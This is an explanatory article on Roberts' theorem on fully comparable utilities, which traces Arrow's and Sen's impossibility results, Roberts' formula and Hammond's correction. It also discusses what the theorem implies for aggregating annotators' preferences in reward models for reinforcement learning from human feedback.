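# Roberts' theorem on fully comparable utilities and the aggregation of human preferences for AI systems

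## Utility scales, comparisons between people, and learning from human feedback

Roberts' theorem on fully comparable utilities is a result in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. The economist Kevin Roberts published it in 1980. It describes the rankings available to a planner who can compare how well off different people are, and can also compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss. The planner is whoever makes the ranking on the group's behalf, such as a ministry or a committee.

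Developers of AI systems now do something that looks much like the planner's job. They ask many people which of two answers from a language model is better, fit one numerical score to all the replies, and train the model to produce answers with high scores. A single score for everybody resembles a common utility scale. Whether Roberts' theorem justifies using one depends on what utility numbers mean, and most of the groundwork on that question comes from two other economists, Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen.

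### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options a person likes better. Here, each option is a social state, which is a complete description of an outcome for everyone, including what each person receives.

How much utility numbers mean depends on their scale, as with temperature. Suppose someone sorts three days from coldest to warmest and labels them 1, 2 and 3. The labels 1, 5 and 90 would do just as well, since the labels record only the order. A thermometer also measures how large the differences are. Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same day, but on both scales the rise from 10 to 20 °C is as large as the rise from 20 to 30 °C. It isn't meaningful on either scale to say that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C, because each puts its zero at an arbitrary point. Such ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin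 scale, which starts at absolute zero.

Ordinal utility is like the labels on the days, and cardinal utility is like the thermometer. Here are three ways to number the preferences of one person, Ann.

| State | Numbering A | Numbering B | Numbering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| y | 4 | 38 | 9 |
| z | 2 | 34 | 2 |

All three numberings put x above y and y above z, so they are the same on an ordinal view. In both A and B, the step from y up to x is three times the step from z up to y (6 against 2, and 12 against 4), because B is A doubled with 30 added. In C, the step from y up to x is much smaller than the step from z up to y. On a cardinal view, A and B therefore carry the same information, and C represents different preferences. Choices between gambles can reveal the difference. If Ann maximises expected utility, then under A and B she is indifferent between y for certain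 and a gamble with a 25% chance of x and a 75% chance of z. Under C she much prefers y.

None of this relates Ann's 10 to anybody else's 10.

### Arrow's theorem

Economists in the utilitarian tradition had long added up different people's utilities without much worry. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded much of the profession that such sums had no scientific basis. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, quotes Robbins' remark that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Arrow, writing in 1951, went along with the ban and asked what a planner could still do with nothing but each person's ranking of the states. He wanted a rule that turns any list of individual rankings into a social ranking, and he set four conditions on it:

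- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule produces a complete and consistent social ranking whatever rankings people happen to have.
- **Independence.** The social ranking of two states depends only on how people rank those two states.
- **Pareto.** If everybody prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- **No dictator.** There is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

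Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four when there are at least three states and a finite group of two or more people.

Familiar voting methods each break one of the conditions, and majority voting breaks the first. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives the classic example. One person ranks the states x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority ranking is circular.

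The Borda count gives each state points according to its place in each person's ranking. It always yields a consistent order, but it fails independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* has an example with fifteen people and four states, where a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. State z beats x by 52 points to 51. Then only one person changes their ranking, from y, x, z, w to x, y, w, z. Now x beats z by 52 to 51, even though everyone still orders x and z as they did before.

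### Sen's step: utility numbers with limits on their use

In 1970 Sen proposed giving the planner more information in the form of a utility profile, which is a list of utility functions over the social states, one for each person. A social welfare functional is a rule that turns each utility profile into one social ranking of the states. Arrow's conditions carry over with small changes. For instance, independence now requires the social ranking of two states to depend only on people's utilities in those two states.

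Utility numbers can look more informative than they are. If Ann's utilities are merely ordinal, only their order carries information, so a planner should not draw conclusions from the fact that one of them is 10 rather than 90. Sen dealt with this through invariance conditions, which require the social ranking to stay the same when the utilities are rewritten without changing the information they carry. Similarly, a ranking of people by height should not change when the measurements switch from centimetres to inches. The more rewritings a condition covers, the less information the planner can use.

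Different assumptions about what is knowable therefore permit different rewritings. The table follows the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia and in Blackorby and Bossert's *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004). In the table, uᵢ is person i's utility, φ is any increasing function, a is any positive number and b is any number. A subscript i on φ, a or b means that it may differ from person to person.

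| Information | Permitted rewriting of uᵢ | A sentence that becomes meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | φᵢ(uᵢ) | Ann is better off in x than in y. |
| Cardinal, no comparison | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Ann gains three times as much from y to x as from z to y. |
| Levels only | φ(uᵢ) | Ann in x is better off than Ben in y. |
| Units only | auᵢ + bᵢ | Ann gains more from the move to x than Ben loses. |
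| Cardinal full comparability | auᵢ + b | Ann's lead over Ben is twice as large in x as in y. |
| Ratio scale | auᵢ | Ann in x is twice as well off as Ben in y. |

The rows are not strictly ordered by strength, because neither level comparability nor unit comparability implies the other. Level comparability lets a planner judge whether one person in one state is better off than another person in another state. Unit comparability lets a planner weigh one person's gain against another's loss. A planner might know that Ben is worse off than Ann but have no idea whether a given change helps him more than it hurts her. Cardinal full comparability, which Roberts' theorem assumes, combines the two. It allows utilities to be changed only by a scaling factor and an added constant that are the same for everyone. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002)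 shows that it makes the ratio between any two utility gaps meaningful, including gaps between different people. The ratio scale also fixes a common zero.

Comparing either levels or units of utility between people is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. With levels alone, a planner can rank states by the utility of the worst-off person in each (maximin). With units alone, a planner can rank states by the sum of utilities. Both rules meet all four of Arrow's conditions. The sum needs a common unit because multiplying only Ann's numbers by ten could reverse the ranking, whereas adding a separate constant to each person's numbers raises the total equally in every state and leaves the ranking unchanged. The comparisons don't have to be exact. In Sen's example, one can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total, without knowing exactly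 how each person's utility compares with everyone else's.

Invariance conditions cannot distinguish a real change in welfare from a change of unit, a weakness that Sen noticed in 1977 and that Morreau and Weymark (2016) spell out in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*. Suppose two people have utilities (40, 70) in state x and (50, 50) in state y. A planner might choose x for its higher total. If everyone's welfare then fell by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), the planner might reasonably switch to y, on the view that the worst off come first once anyone drops below some threshold. But if the unit of measurement were also halved, the numbers would return to (40, 70) and (50, 50). Independence would then force the planner back to x, although the change of unit has made no one better off. Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to make the measurement scale an input to the functional along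 with the utilities, which are the only input in the standard framework that Roberts used.

### Why cardinal numbers alone do not help

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds under the same four conditions even when utilities are cardinal, if they cannot be compared between people. Cardinal utilities contain much more information than rankings, and choices among gambles can supply them separately for each person.

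The proof starts with two states, x and y, and any two utility profiles that agree on how each person ranks x and y. For example, in the first profile Ann has 10 in x and 4 in y, while Ben has 3 in x and 5 in y. In the second, Ann has 1 in x and 0 in y, while Ben has 0 in x and 100 in y. The two profiles look very different, because choosing x over y gives Ann 6 more and Ben 2 less in the first, but Ann 1 more and Ben 100 less in the second.

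But without comparability, the planner must allow each person's utilities to be rescaled separately. Dividing Ann's utilities by 6 and subtracting 2/3 turns her 10 and 4 into 1 and 0. Multiplying Ben's by 50 and subtracting 150 turns his 3 and 5 into 0 and 100. The rescaled first profile now matches the second on x and y. By invariance, the rescaling can't change the social ranking, and by independence, utilities for other options can't affect how x and y are ranked. So the planner has to rank x and y the same way in both situations.

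The trick always works, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Blackorby and Bossert give the general formulas. To turn a person's utilities u and v in two states into new values u′ and v′ in the same order, set

aᵢ = (v′ − u′) / (v − u) and bᵢ = (vu′ − uv′) / (v − u).

The scaling factor aᵢ is positive because the order is the same. If u and v are equal, adding a constant is enough. The social ranking of each pair of states can therefore depend only on who prefers which, so Arrow's result applies. Roberts explains the same point in words. Cardinality adds the ability to compare two differences in one person's utility, but that takes at least three states, and independence lets the planner look at only two.

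The explanation also shows that dropping independence is another way out. D'Aspremont and Gevers discuss relative utilitarianism, a rule that rescales each person's utilities so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then adds them up. Rescaling people's utilities separately beforehand cannot affect the result, since the first step undoes it. But every comparison then depends on which states are on the list. They report Arrow's complaint that adding an option everybody considers the worst may change the order of the top options.

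### How a model learns from many people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a widely used method for adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the basic version, in which human annotators see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the one they prefer. In other versions, they rank several responses or give each a score. The annotators may be crowdworkers or contractors, and the developer decides what they should look for, such as helpfulness or lack of bias. The choices then go into one dataset.

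Next the developer fits a reward model, a learned function that scores the system's outputs to predict which ones people prefer. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks response A over response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being picked. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when this penalty is weak, even a small gap in score can shift the model's behaviour a lot, so small errors in the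 scores can cause large errors in its behaviour.

Developers aggregate preferences when they fit the reward model. The formula gives each response a single score, regardless of who is choosing, so it treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth, even if annotators really want different things. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised case with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. This ranking also violates independence. Suppose the fifteen people in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example were annotators ranking four responses, with every pair compared equally often. The reward model would put z first, but would switch to x after one annotator reordered some other responses. Some developers reduce each comparison to a majority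 verdict before fitting, which leads instead to the Copeland rule, where responses are ranked by how many majority contests they win. Either way, the developer has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that when the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result does not express society's preferences at all.

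### The question and its two readings

The gaps between fitted scores reflect how often people choose one response over another, which need not match how much any of them gains, so a voting rule is not yet a sum of utilities. Many people would still like to read the score as something like average utility, which makes sense only if the utilities share a unit. The question of whether Roberts' theorem justifies putting everyone on one scale can be read in two opposite ways.

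On one reading, Roberts' theorem assumes that a developer can compare both levels and gains in utility across the annotators, and it identifies which ways of combining their utilities are then acceptable. Under Roberts' conditions, the ranking must follow average utility, adjusted by a term for how far people's utilities spread around the average. The theorem doesn't supply the comparisons, so a developer who relies on it has to make them separately. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe a "preparation stage" in which the observer selects utility functions that are already comparable, and they warn that others may not agree with the selection.

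The other reading starts from the ranking. If a planner consistently ranks enough states in which Ann gains and Ben loses, the planner will behave as though there were a definite rate of exchange between their utilities. A trained reward model also ranks outcomes on which people disagree. Perhaps nobody needs to establish comparability beforehand, because a sufficiently consistent ordering already implies it. This leaves open whether such a rate would be a fact about Ann and Ben or only a record of how much weight the planner gives each of them.

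## What Roberts proved

Both readings start from a theorem that Roberts published in *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The article considers several assumptions about what utility numbers mean, and the theorem concerns one of them, cardinal full comparability.

### The theorem

Roberts puts five conditions on the social welfare functional. Three are Arrow's unrestricted domain, independence and Pareto, restated for utility profiles. The other two are:

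- **Continuity.** It is always possible to lower everybody's utilities by some very small amounts without changing the ranking.
- **Invariance.** Replacing each person's uᵢ by auᵢ + b, with the same positive a and the same b for everyone, does not change the ranking.

Under these conditions there is a function W that gives a score to any list of utilities u = (u₁, …, uₙ), and x ranks above y whenever the utilities in x have the higher score. The function has the form

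W(u) = ū + g(u₁ − ū, …, uₙ − ū),

where ū is the average utility and g depends only on how far each person stands above or below the average. W is continuous, and it rises whenever everybody's utility rises. The function g is homogeneous of degree one, which means that multiplying all the deviations by a positive number multiplies g by the same number. Take the utilities (8, 14). The average is 11 and the deviations are −3 and +3. If g is −1 here, the score is 10. For (5, 17) the average is still 11 but the deviations have doubled, so g must be −2 and the score 9.

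A surprising variety of rules fit the formula.

| Rule | W | g |
|---|---|---|
| Average (ranks like the sum when the population is fixed) | ū | 0 |
| Maximin | Lowest utility | Lowest deviation |
| Median | Middle utility | Middle deviation |
| Weighted average | Σwᵢuᵢ, with weights that add up to 1 | The same weighted average of the deviations |
| Ann decides | Ann's utility | Ann's deviation |

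The last row is correct because the five conditions don't include Arrow's ban on dictators. A planner who can compare everyone's utility may still ignore everyone except Ann. Ruling that out takes a further condition, such as anonymity, which requires the planner to treat people alike whatever their names.

Unrestricted domain is also a stronger assumption than it looks. D'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, points out that if the states are ways of dividing a fixed income, it seems unreasonable to allow for people whose utility falls as their income rises. The usual defence is that the theory covers any set of states, so there are no grounds for excluding a profile in advance. The proof needs unrestricted domain because it constructs the profiles it uses.

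### Why the formula has this shape

The proof first shows that the planner's ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in them. Suppose the planner ranks x above y when people's utilities are u in x and v in y, and that in a second profile two other states, x′ and y′, also give u and v. Unrestricted domain allows a third profile in which x and x′ both give u, while y and y′ both give v. By independence, x ranks above y there too. If the planner is indifferent between two states that give each person the same utility in both, x′ is as good as x and y′ is as good as y, so x′ ranks above y′ in the third profile. By independence, x′ also ranks above y′ in the second.

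Roberts does not assume that the planner is indifferent between states with identical utilities, so the proof cannot rely on this. In the third profile, let x′ give everybody slightly more than u, and y′ slightly less than v. By the Pareto condition, x′ ranks above x and y above y′, so x′ again ranks above y′. The utilities of x′ and y′ now differ slightly from u and v, and Roberts uses the continuity condition to close these gaps.

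The next step is to find a single number for each list of utilities. The planner can compare (8, 14) with lists in which Ann and Ben have equal utility. By Pareto, (15, 15) is better than (8, 14) and (7, 7) is worse. The planner's verdict switches somewhere in between, and by Pareto, it can switch only once. The switching point is W(8, 14). In general, W(u) is the equal level of utility that is just as good as u, and it lies between the lowest and highest utility in u. If W(u) is greater than W(v), then u is better than v, because u is just as good as a higher equal level.

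Now the invariance condition comes in. Suppose W(8, 14) = 10. Doubling all the utilities and adding 3 turns (8, 14) into (19, 31), and turns (10, 10) into (23, 23). The ranking may not change, so the new switching point has to be 23. The same reasoning works for any permitted rewriting:

W(au + b) = aW(u) + b.

Setting a = 1 and b = −ū subtracts the average from everyone's utility. This gives W(u − ū) = W(u) − ū, or

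W(u) = ū + W(u − ū).

The second term, called g, depends only on the deviations from the average. Setting b = 0 instead shows that multiplying the deviations by a multiplies g by a, which completes the formula. Conversely, any such g that makes W continuous and makes it rise when everybody gains yields a ranking that meets all five conditions.

Pareto limits how heavily g can penalise inequality. Suppose a planner with 101 people scores each state by average utility minus half the standard deviation. In state x, 100 people have 0 and one person has 101. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 10, so the score is −4. In state y, everyone has −1, so the score is −1. The planner would choose y, although everyone is better off in x. To satisfy Pareto, the planner can give the standard deviation a weight of at most 1/10 with 101 people, and at most 1/√(n − 1) with n people, which is about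 a thousandth for a population of a million.

### Two people

With only two people, one number describes the whole family of rules that treat them alike. The deviations are always equal and opposite, and each is half the gap between the two utilities. Since g must grow in proportion to the gap, the score has to be

W = average − k × (half the gap),

with k between −1 and 1. At k = 0 the planner follows the average, and at k = 1 the lower of the two utilities. A negative k favours the better-off person, and at k = −1 only that person counts.

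The score also equals (1 + k)/2 times the lower utility plus (1 − k)/2 times the higher one, so k sets the weight on each person's utility. At k = 1/3, the worse-off person gets a weight of 2/3 and the better-off person 1/3, so the planner accepts a one-unit loss to the worse-off person only if the better-off person gains at least two units. At k = 1/2 the gain must be at least three units, and at k = 1 no gain is large enough.

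Roberts returned to the theorem in 2006 with a two-person example that corresponds to k = 1/3.

| Utilities | Average | Half the gap | Score at k = 0 | Score at k = 1/3 | Score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (9, 12) | 10.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 9 |
| (8, 14) | 11 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| (6, 18) | 12 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

A planner who finds (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good must also find (10, 10) as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). Halving all the utilities in the original pair gives (5, 5) and (4, 7), and adding 5 then gives (10, 10) and (9, 12). Doubling the original utilities and subtracting 10 gives (10, 10) and (6, 18). The planner's judgment about one modest departure from equality therefore determines every other case. On a graph with Ann's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other, lists with the same score lie on two straight half-lines that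 meet at a point of perfect equality.

If the planner need not treat Ann and Ben alike, k can take one value when Ann is better off and another when Ben is. D'Aspremont and Gevers state the two-person result this way, with one pair of weights on each side of the line of equality.

For larger groups, their survey describes a narrower family of rules than the formula with the average and g allows. These "min-of-means" rules must also satisfy a convexity condition, which says that if u is at least as good as v, then any mixture of the two is also at least as good as v. Under such a rule, the planner has a set of weightings of the people, computes the weighted average of their utilities under each, and takes the lowest result. The rule is a weighted average if the set contains only one weighting, and maximin if it contains every possible weighting, because the lowest result then comes from putting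 all the weight on the worst-off person. The rule with k = 1/3 uses the weightings from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/3, 2/3).

These rules all fit Roberts' formula, because subtracting the average from everybody's utility lowers every weighted average by the same amount. The median rule also meets all of Roberts' conditions, but it isn't one of these rules because it violates convexity. Among three people, (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 10) both have a median of 10, but the list halfway between them, (5, 5, 10), has a median of 5. Even with convexity, d'Aspremont and Gevers see "an embarrassment of riches" and turn to further axioms, some of which single out the sum.

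### Ties

Under the theorem, a state with a higher score always ranks above one with a lower score, but when two states have the same score, either may rank above the other.

A planner who follows the leximin rule compares states by their worst-off person and, if there is a tie, by the next worst-off. Leximin ranks (2, 9) above (2, 5), although the lowest utility is 2 in both. The function W for this planner is just the lowest utility, the same as for maximin, and it does not determine how to break the tie. Tie-breakers need not involve utility. For example, a planner might add up utilities and, when two totals are equal, choose the state that preserves an old forest.

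The one-way guarantee is meaningful because W must rise when everybody gains. Otherwise W could give every list the same score, and the guarantee would hold trivially because no score would ever be higher than another. The requirement means that any tie disappears as soon as everyone in one of the two states becomes even slightly better off, so the planner has discretion only over exact ties. D'Aspremont and Gevers also show that only one continuous ordering of utility lists can fit a given functional, so two planners with different W functions rank some states differently.

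The planner must be indifferent between states with equal scores if the planner's ranking is itself continuous. If x and y have equal scores, x ranks above y once everyone's utility in x rises by any small amount. As that amount shrinks to zero, continuity requires x to remain at least as good as y. The same argument with the states swapped shows that y is at least as good as x. Leximin is not continuous, because it ranks (2 + ε, 5) above (2, 9) for every ε > 0 but ranks (2, 5) below (2, 9).

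### Hammond's correction

Roberts' original continuity condition was too weak. The economist Peter Hammond circulated a correction in 1999, and his *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (2020) gives a counterexample with two people. Its ranking meets unrestricted domain, independence, Pareto and Roberts' continuity condition, but no continuous W fits it. The planner scores states as follows, where v₁ and v₂ are the two people's utilities.

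| Utilities | Score |
|---|---|
| v₁ + v₂ is zero or negative | v₁ + v₂ |
| v₁ + 2v₂ and 2v₁ + v₂ are both positive | 1 + the smaller of v₁ + 2v₂ and 2v₁ + v₂ |
| Anything in between | exp[(v₁ + 2v₂)(2v₁ + v₂) / 3(v₁ + v₂)] |

The scores in the last row are above 0 and at most 1. They belong to two wedges on the graph, where one person's utility is positive and the other's is negative. The problem is that (0, 0) scores 0, while lists arbitrarily close to it score 1. For example, (2, −1), (0.2, −0.1) and (0.02, −0.01) all score exactly 1. For every score in the wedges, the lists with that score form a curve that runs into (0, 0).

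Suppose some continuous W fit this ranking. It would be constant along each curve, because the planner is indifferent between points on the same curve and any difference in W implies a strict preference. By continuity, its value on every curve would equal its value at (0, 0), so W would be constant throughout the wedges. But (2, −1) and (1.5, −1.2) both lie in a wedge, and W must be higher at (2, −1) because both people are better off there. This is a contradiction, so no continuous W fits the ranking.

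This ranking satisfies Roberts' condition because the condition only requires that some small reduction in everybody's utilities leave the ranking unchanged, and the reduction may differ from one list to the next. In the counterexample, the reductions shrink towards zero as lists approach (0, 0) from above. Hammond's replacement, pairwise continuity, sets a minimum reduction. For any margin ε, there must be a single amount ε′ that works for every profile and pair of states. Whenever x ranks above y, x must also rank above y in some profile where everybody's utility is lower by more than ε′ in x, and by less than ε, if at all, in y.

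The correction makes no difference to the formula for cardinal full comparability. Under this kind of invariance, subtracting the same constant from everybody's utility in every state leaves the planner's ranking unchanged, so any constant between ε′ and ε already satisfies the new condition. Invariance also rules out the counterexample, in which the planner is indifferent between (2, −1) and (0.02, −0.01). Subtracting 1 from every utility gives (1, −2) and (−0.98, −1.01), which score −1 and −1.99, so the planner is no longer indifferent. D'Aspremont and Gevers accordingly state their version of the underlying result without a separate continuity condition.

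Hammond finds that the repaired condition also holds under most of the other assumptions about utility that Roberts considered, including Arrow's ordinal utility without comparisons. The exception is the ratio scale. If all utilities are positive, taking their logarithms solves the problem, but if they can also be negative or zero, the theorem seems not to apply.

### What the planner must ignore

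Roberts argued in 2006 that full comparability still leaves a planner unable to act on some ordinary moral concerns, even though economists tend to think it provides a lot of information.

The planner cannot take into account how badly off people are in absolute terms, because adding a constant to everybody's utility leaves all comparisons of levels and gains unchanged. It therefore cannot distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches. At k = 1/3, (10, 10) is as good as (8, 14). Subtracting 9 from every utility gives (1, 1) and (−1, 5), which must also be equally good. Many people would feel differently about the second pair if zero were the point at which life stops being worth living. But zero has no special meaning under cardinal full comparability, so the planner cannot use it to rank the two outcomes.

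The formula also can't take into account how severe the inequality is. The penalty per unit of inequality is the same however large the gap, so a planner can't tolerate small gaps between people and object strongly to large ones, as they might reasonably want to. In Roberts' words, attitudes to small deviations from equality are "fully inherited" by attitudes to large ones. Both limits matter only to people whose views fall between utilitarianism, which ignores inequality in utility, and maximin, which always gives it as much weight as possible.

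One popular intermediate view gives extra weight to gains for the worse off by adding up, say, the square roots of people's utilities. Under this rule, (0, 16) and (4, 4) are equally good, since the square roots in each add up to 4. Adding 9 to every utility gives (9, 25) and (13, 13), whose square roots add up to 8 and about 7.2, so the unequal state now ranks higher. The rule therefore fails the invariance condition.

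This restriction still allows a planner to favour the poor when distributing money. If an extra £100 raises a poor person's utility more than a rich person's, maximising the sum of utilities favours giving it to the poor person. The restriction applies to inequality in the utilities themselves, which already reflect the effect of money on each person.

To respond to the extent of inequality, Roberts suggests, a planner seems to need an independent yardstick. He discusses one based on income. Fix a benchmark situation, such as good health, and ask what income a person would need in that situation to be exactly as well off as now. Someone who is ill and earns £50,000 might be as well off as they would be in good health on £30,000. The planner can then compare people by these amounts, and is free to use scoring rules that depend on their absolute size. Roberts' example, for two people with amounts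 m₁ and m₂, is

m₁ + m₂ + m₁² + m₂².

This rule gives both (1, 5) and (3, 4) a score of 32. If the amounts were utilities with an arbitrary unit, the rule would be unacceptable, because tripling every amount changes the scores to 252 and 246, breaking the tie. Amounts in pounds avoid this problem because the unit is fixed. But using them requires a conjecture about how income relates to utility, since two people may need the same benchmark income without being equally well off on it.

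Whether such estimates are legitimate depends on why the information was missing. If it is meaningless to say that someone's utility is above or below zero, no amount of data will help. If it is meaningful but the planner does not know which is true, it makes sense to estimate the answer from the available evidence. Roberts considers the limits of the standard framework most serious in the first case.

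### Where the comparisons enter

The theorem assumes that utilities are comparable between people. Its conditions restrict how the planner uses the numbers in a utility profile, but not how anyone arrived at them.

Suppose the planner uses k = 1/3 and is choosing between x, with utilities (10, 10), and y, with utilities (7, 14). The scores are 10 and 9⅓, so the planner chooses x. Now suppose somebody measures Ben's utility in units half the size, which doubles his numbers. The utilities become (10, 20) in x and (7, 28) in y, the scores become 13⅓ and 14, and the planner chooses y. Ann and Ben have the same preferences as before, including their preferences among gambles. Both profiles belong to the unrestricted domain, and the planner meets all five conditions. The theorem gives no reason to think that either profile uses the right units for Ben.

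A developer who rescales each annotator's ratings to run from 0 to 10 has likewise chosen one of many possible profiles. Roberts' theorem would apply to that profile, and it would also apply if the developer had rescaled some annotators' ratings to run from 0 to 20.

Most of the literature assumes that someone has compared different people's utilities, though *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) attempts to justify unit comparability from a separate account of what makes utilities comparable. The theorem also does not help when several people have made these comparisons and disagree. In *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Roberts (1996) found that under mild conditions only a dictatorial rule can merge conflicting comparisons of levels and differences.

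Even when the comparisons are sound, turning them into numbers takes more information than independence seems to require. Roberts shows this with a planner who can only rank gains and losses by size. Suppose moving from y to x helps Ann and hurts Ben and Cal. Ann's gain is the largest change, followed by Ben's loss and then Cal's. If the gain is 10 and the losses are 2 and 1, the total is higher in x, but if the losses are 9 and 8, it is lower. Both cases fit the same ranking, so a planner who looks only at x and y cannot use the total to rank them.

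The planner can settle the matter using a further state, z. Suppose that moving from y to z would benefit Ben by exactly as much as moving from y to x would hurt Cal. Ben's and Cal's losses together then equal the difference between Ben's utility in z and his utility in x, so the planner only has to compare that difference with Ann's gain. If there are enough states like z, the planner can use rankings of differences to put everybody's gains and losses on a numerical scale and add them up.

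The independence condition allows this, because it applies only once the utility numbers exist. It prevents the planner from using people's utilities in z to rank x and y, but not from using z to work out their utilities in x and y. Roberts also considers a stricter version, under which the planner may use only the ranking of gains and losses between x and y. Then the only rule that satisfies the counterparts of Arrow's conditions is to give equal weight to two people and none to anybody else. When those two disagree, the larger difference decides the sum, so a ranking is enough. If one person counted twice as much as the other, the planner would need to know whether one difference was more than double the other, and could not tell from a ranking. Roberts remarks that in a society of many millions, rule by two people is not much of an improvement on a dictator.

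## The view that comparability may be assumed and utilities then added

Many economists assume that the planner can compare people's utilities, then look for the best way to combine them. They treat Roberts' theorem as justification for this approach, arguing that people compare one another's welfare anyway, that a planner who has to choose cannot avoid doing so, and that a few further conditions narrow the many rules that fit Roberts' formula to the sum of utilities.

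### Why grant comparability?

D'Aspremont and Gevers suppose that most people at least occasionally rank outcomes on behalf of everybody. Parents do this when they decide which child needs more help, and voters do it when they judge whether a tax hurts one group more than a benefit helps another.

Surveys provide some evidence that such comparisons have a basis. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) concedes that comparisons of reported life satisfaction are imperfect. But if different people's answers had little in common, they would not correlate substantially with objective circumstances and behaviour. The correlations suggest that a 7 means something similar for different people, but they are weaker evidence of a common unit, because Ben's answers would still rise and fall with his health even if each step on his scale were worth two on Ann's.

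A planner who wants to treat people alike also has little choice but to compare their utilities. Such a planner ranks (1, 0) and (0, 1), where Ann's utility is listed first and Ben's second, as equally good because they differ only in who gets what. If the two people's utilities are not comparable, this ranking must still hold when each person's utilities are rescaled separately. Doubling Ann's numbers makes (2, 0) as good as (0, 1). Adding 1 to Ann's original numbers and doubling Ben's makes (2, 0) as good as (1, 2). So (0, 1) must be as good as (1, 2), although both people are better off in the second. Blackorby and Bossert conclude from the general version of this result that reasonable principles require comparisons between people.

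This shows that a planner needs comparisons, but not that they are available. Swapping Ann's 1 for Ben's 1 is fair only if the two numbers stand for the same level of welfare.

### Five further conditions

Roberts' formula still allows the planner to follow the average, the median, the worst-off person or Ann alone. Blackorby and Bossert describe five conditions that narrow the choice:

- **Anonymity.** Swapping people's utilities makes no difference, so (3, 7) is as good as (7, 3). This excludes dictators and unequal weights.
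- **Strong Pareto.** If somebody gains and nobody loses, the outcome is better. This excludes maximin, which ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off.
- **Separability.** People whose utility is the same in both states do not influence how the planner ranks them.
- **Minimal equity.** In at least one case, it is no worse to raise a worse-off person and lower a better-off one, leaving the first still behind. This excludes leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off.
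- **Continuity.** Very small changes in utility do not abruptly reverse the ranking. This excludes leximin.

The table shows how six rules fare. All of them satisfy invariance under cardinal full comparability.

| Rule | Anonymity | Strong Pareto | Separability | Minimal equity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leximax | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
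| Maximin | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average minus a fifth of the gap between best-off and worst-off (three people) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ann decides | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A test of separability

The fifth rule in the table looks like a sensible compromise between total welfare and equality, and separability is the only condition it fails. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a utility of 7 in state x, while in state y Ann has 3 and Ben has 14. The choice does not affect Cal.

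| Cal's utility | State | Utilities (Ann, Ben, Cal) | Average | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (7, 7, 1) | 5 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 1 | y | (3, 14, 1) | 6 | 13 | 3.4 |
| 16 | x | (7, 7, 16) | 10 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 16 | y | (3, 14, 16) | 11 | 13 | 8.4 |

The planner chooses x if Cal is badly off and y if Cal is well off, although Cal's own utility is the same under both. Moving from x to y widens the overall gap by 7 when Cal is at the bottom, because Ben's utility rises and Cal's does not, but by only 4 when Cal is at the top. In both cases, the sum of utilities is higher under y, while leximin ranks x higher.

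With separability, a planner doesn't need to know how well off people are if the decision doesn't affect them. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the exact membership of the group then matters little, as long as everyone affected is included. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, add that subgroups such as generations can then have their own rankings, consistent with the overall one. For an AI developer, separability would mean that recruiting more annotators who are indifferent between two responses could not change which one ranks higher.

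But someone who objects to inequality as such may think Cal's position is relevant, because whether Ann falls to the bottom of society in y depends on where Cal is. Separability rules out this view, so it is a substantial ethical assumption that needs its own defence.

### What remains

Suppose there are at least three people, utilities are fully comparable, and the planner's ranking satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity. In 1978 the economists Deschamps and Gevers showed that the planner then either follows leximin or is weakly utilitarian, which means always ranking a state with a higher total utility above one with a lower total. The result requires at least three people because with only two, separability adds nothing to strong Pareto, and compromises such as the rule with k = 1/3 also satisfy the conditions.

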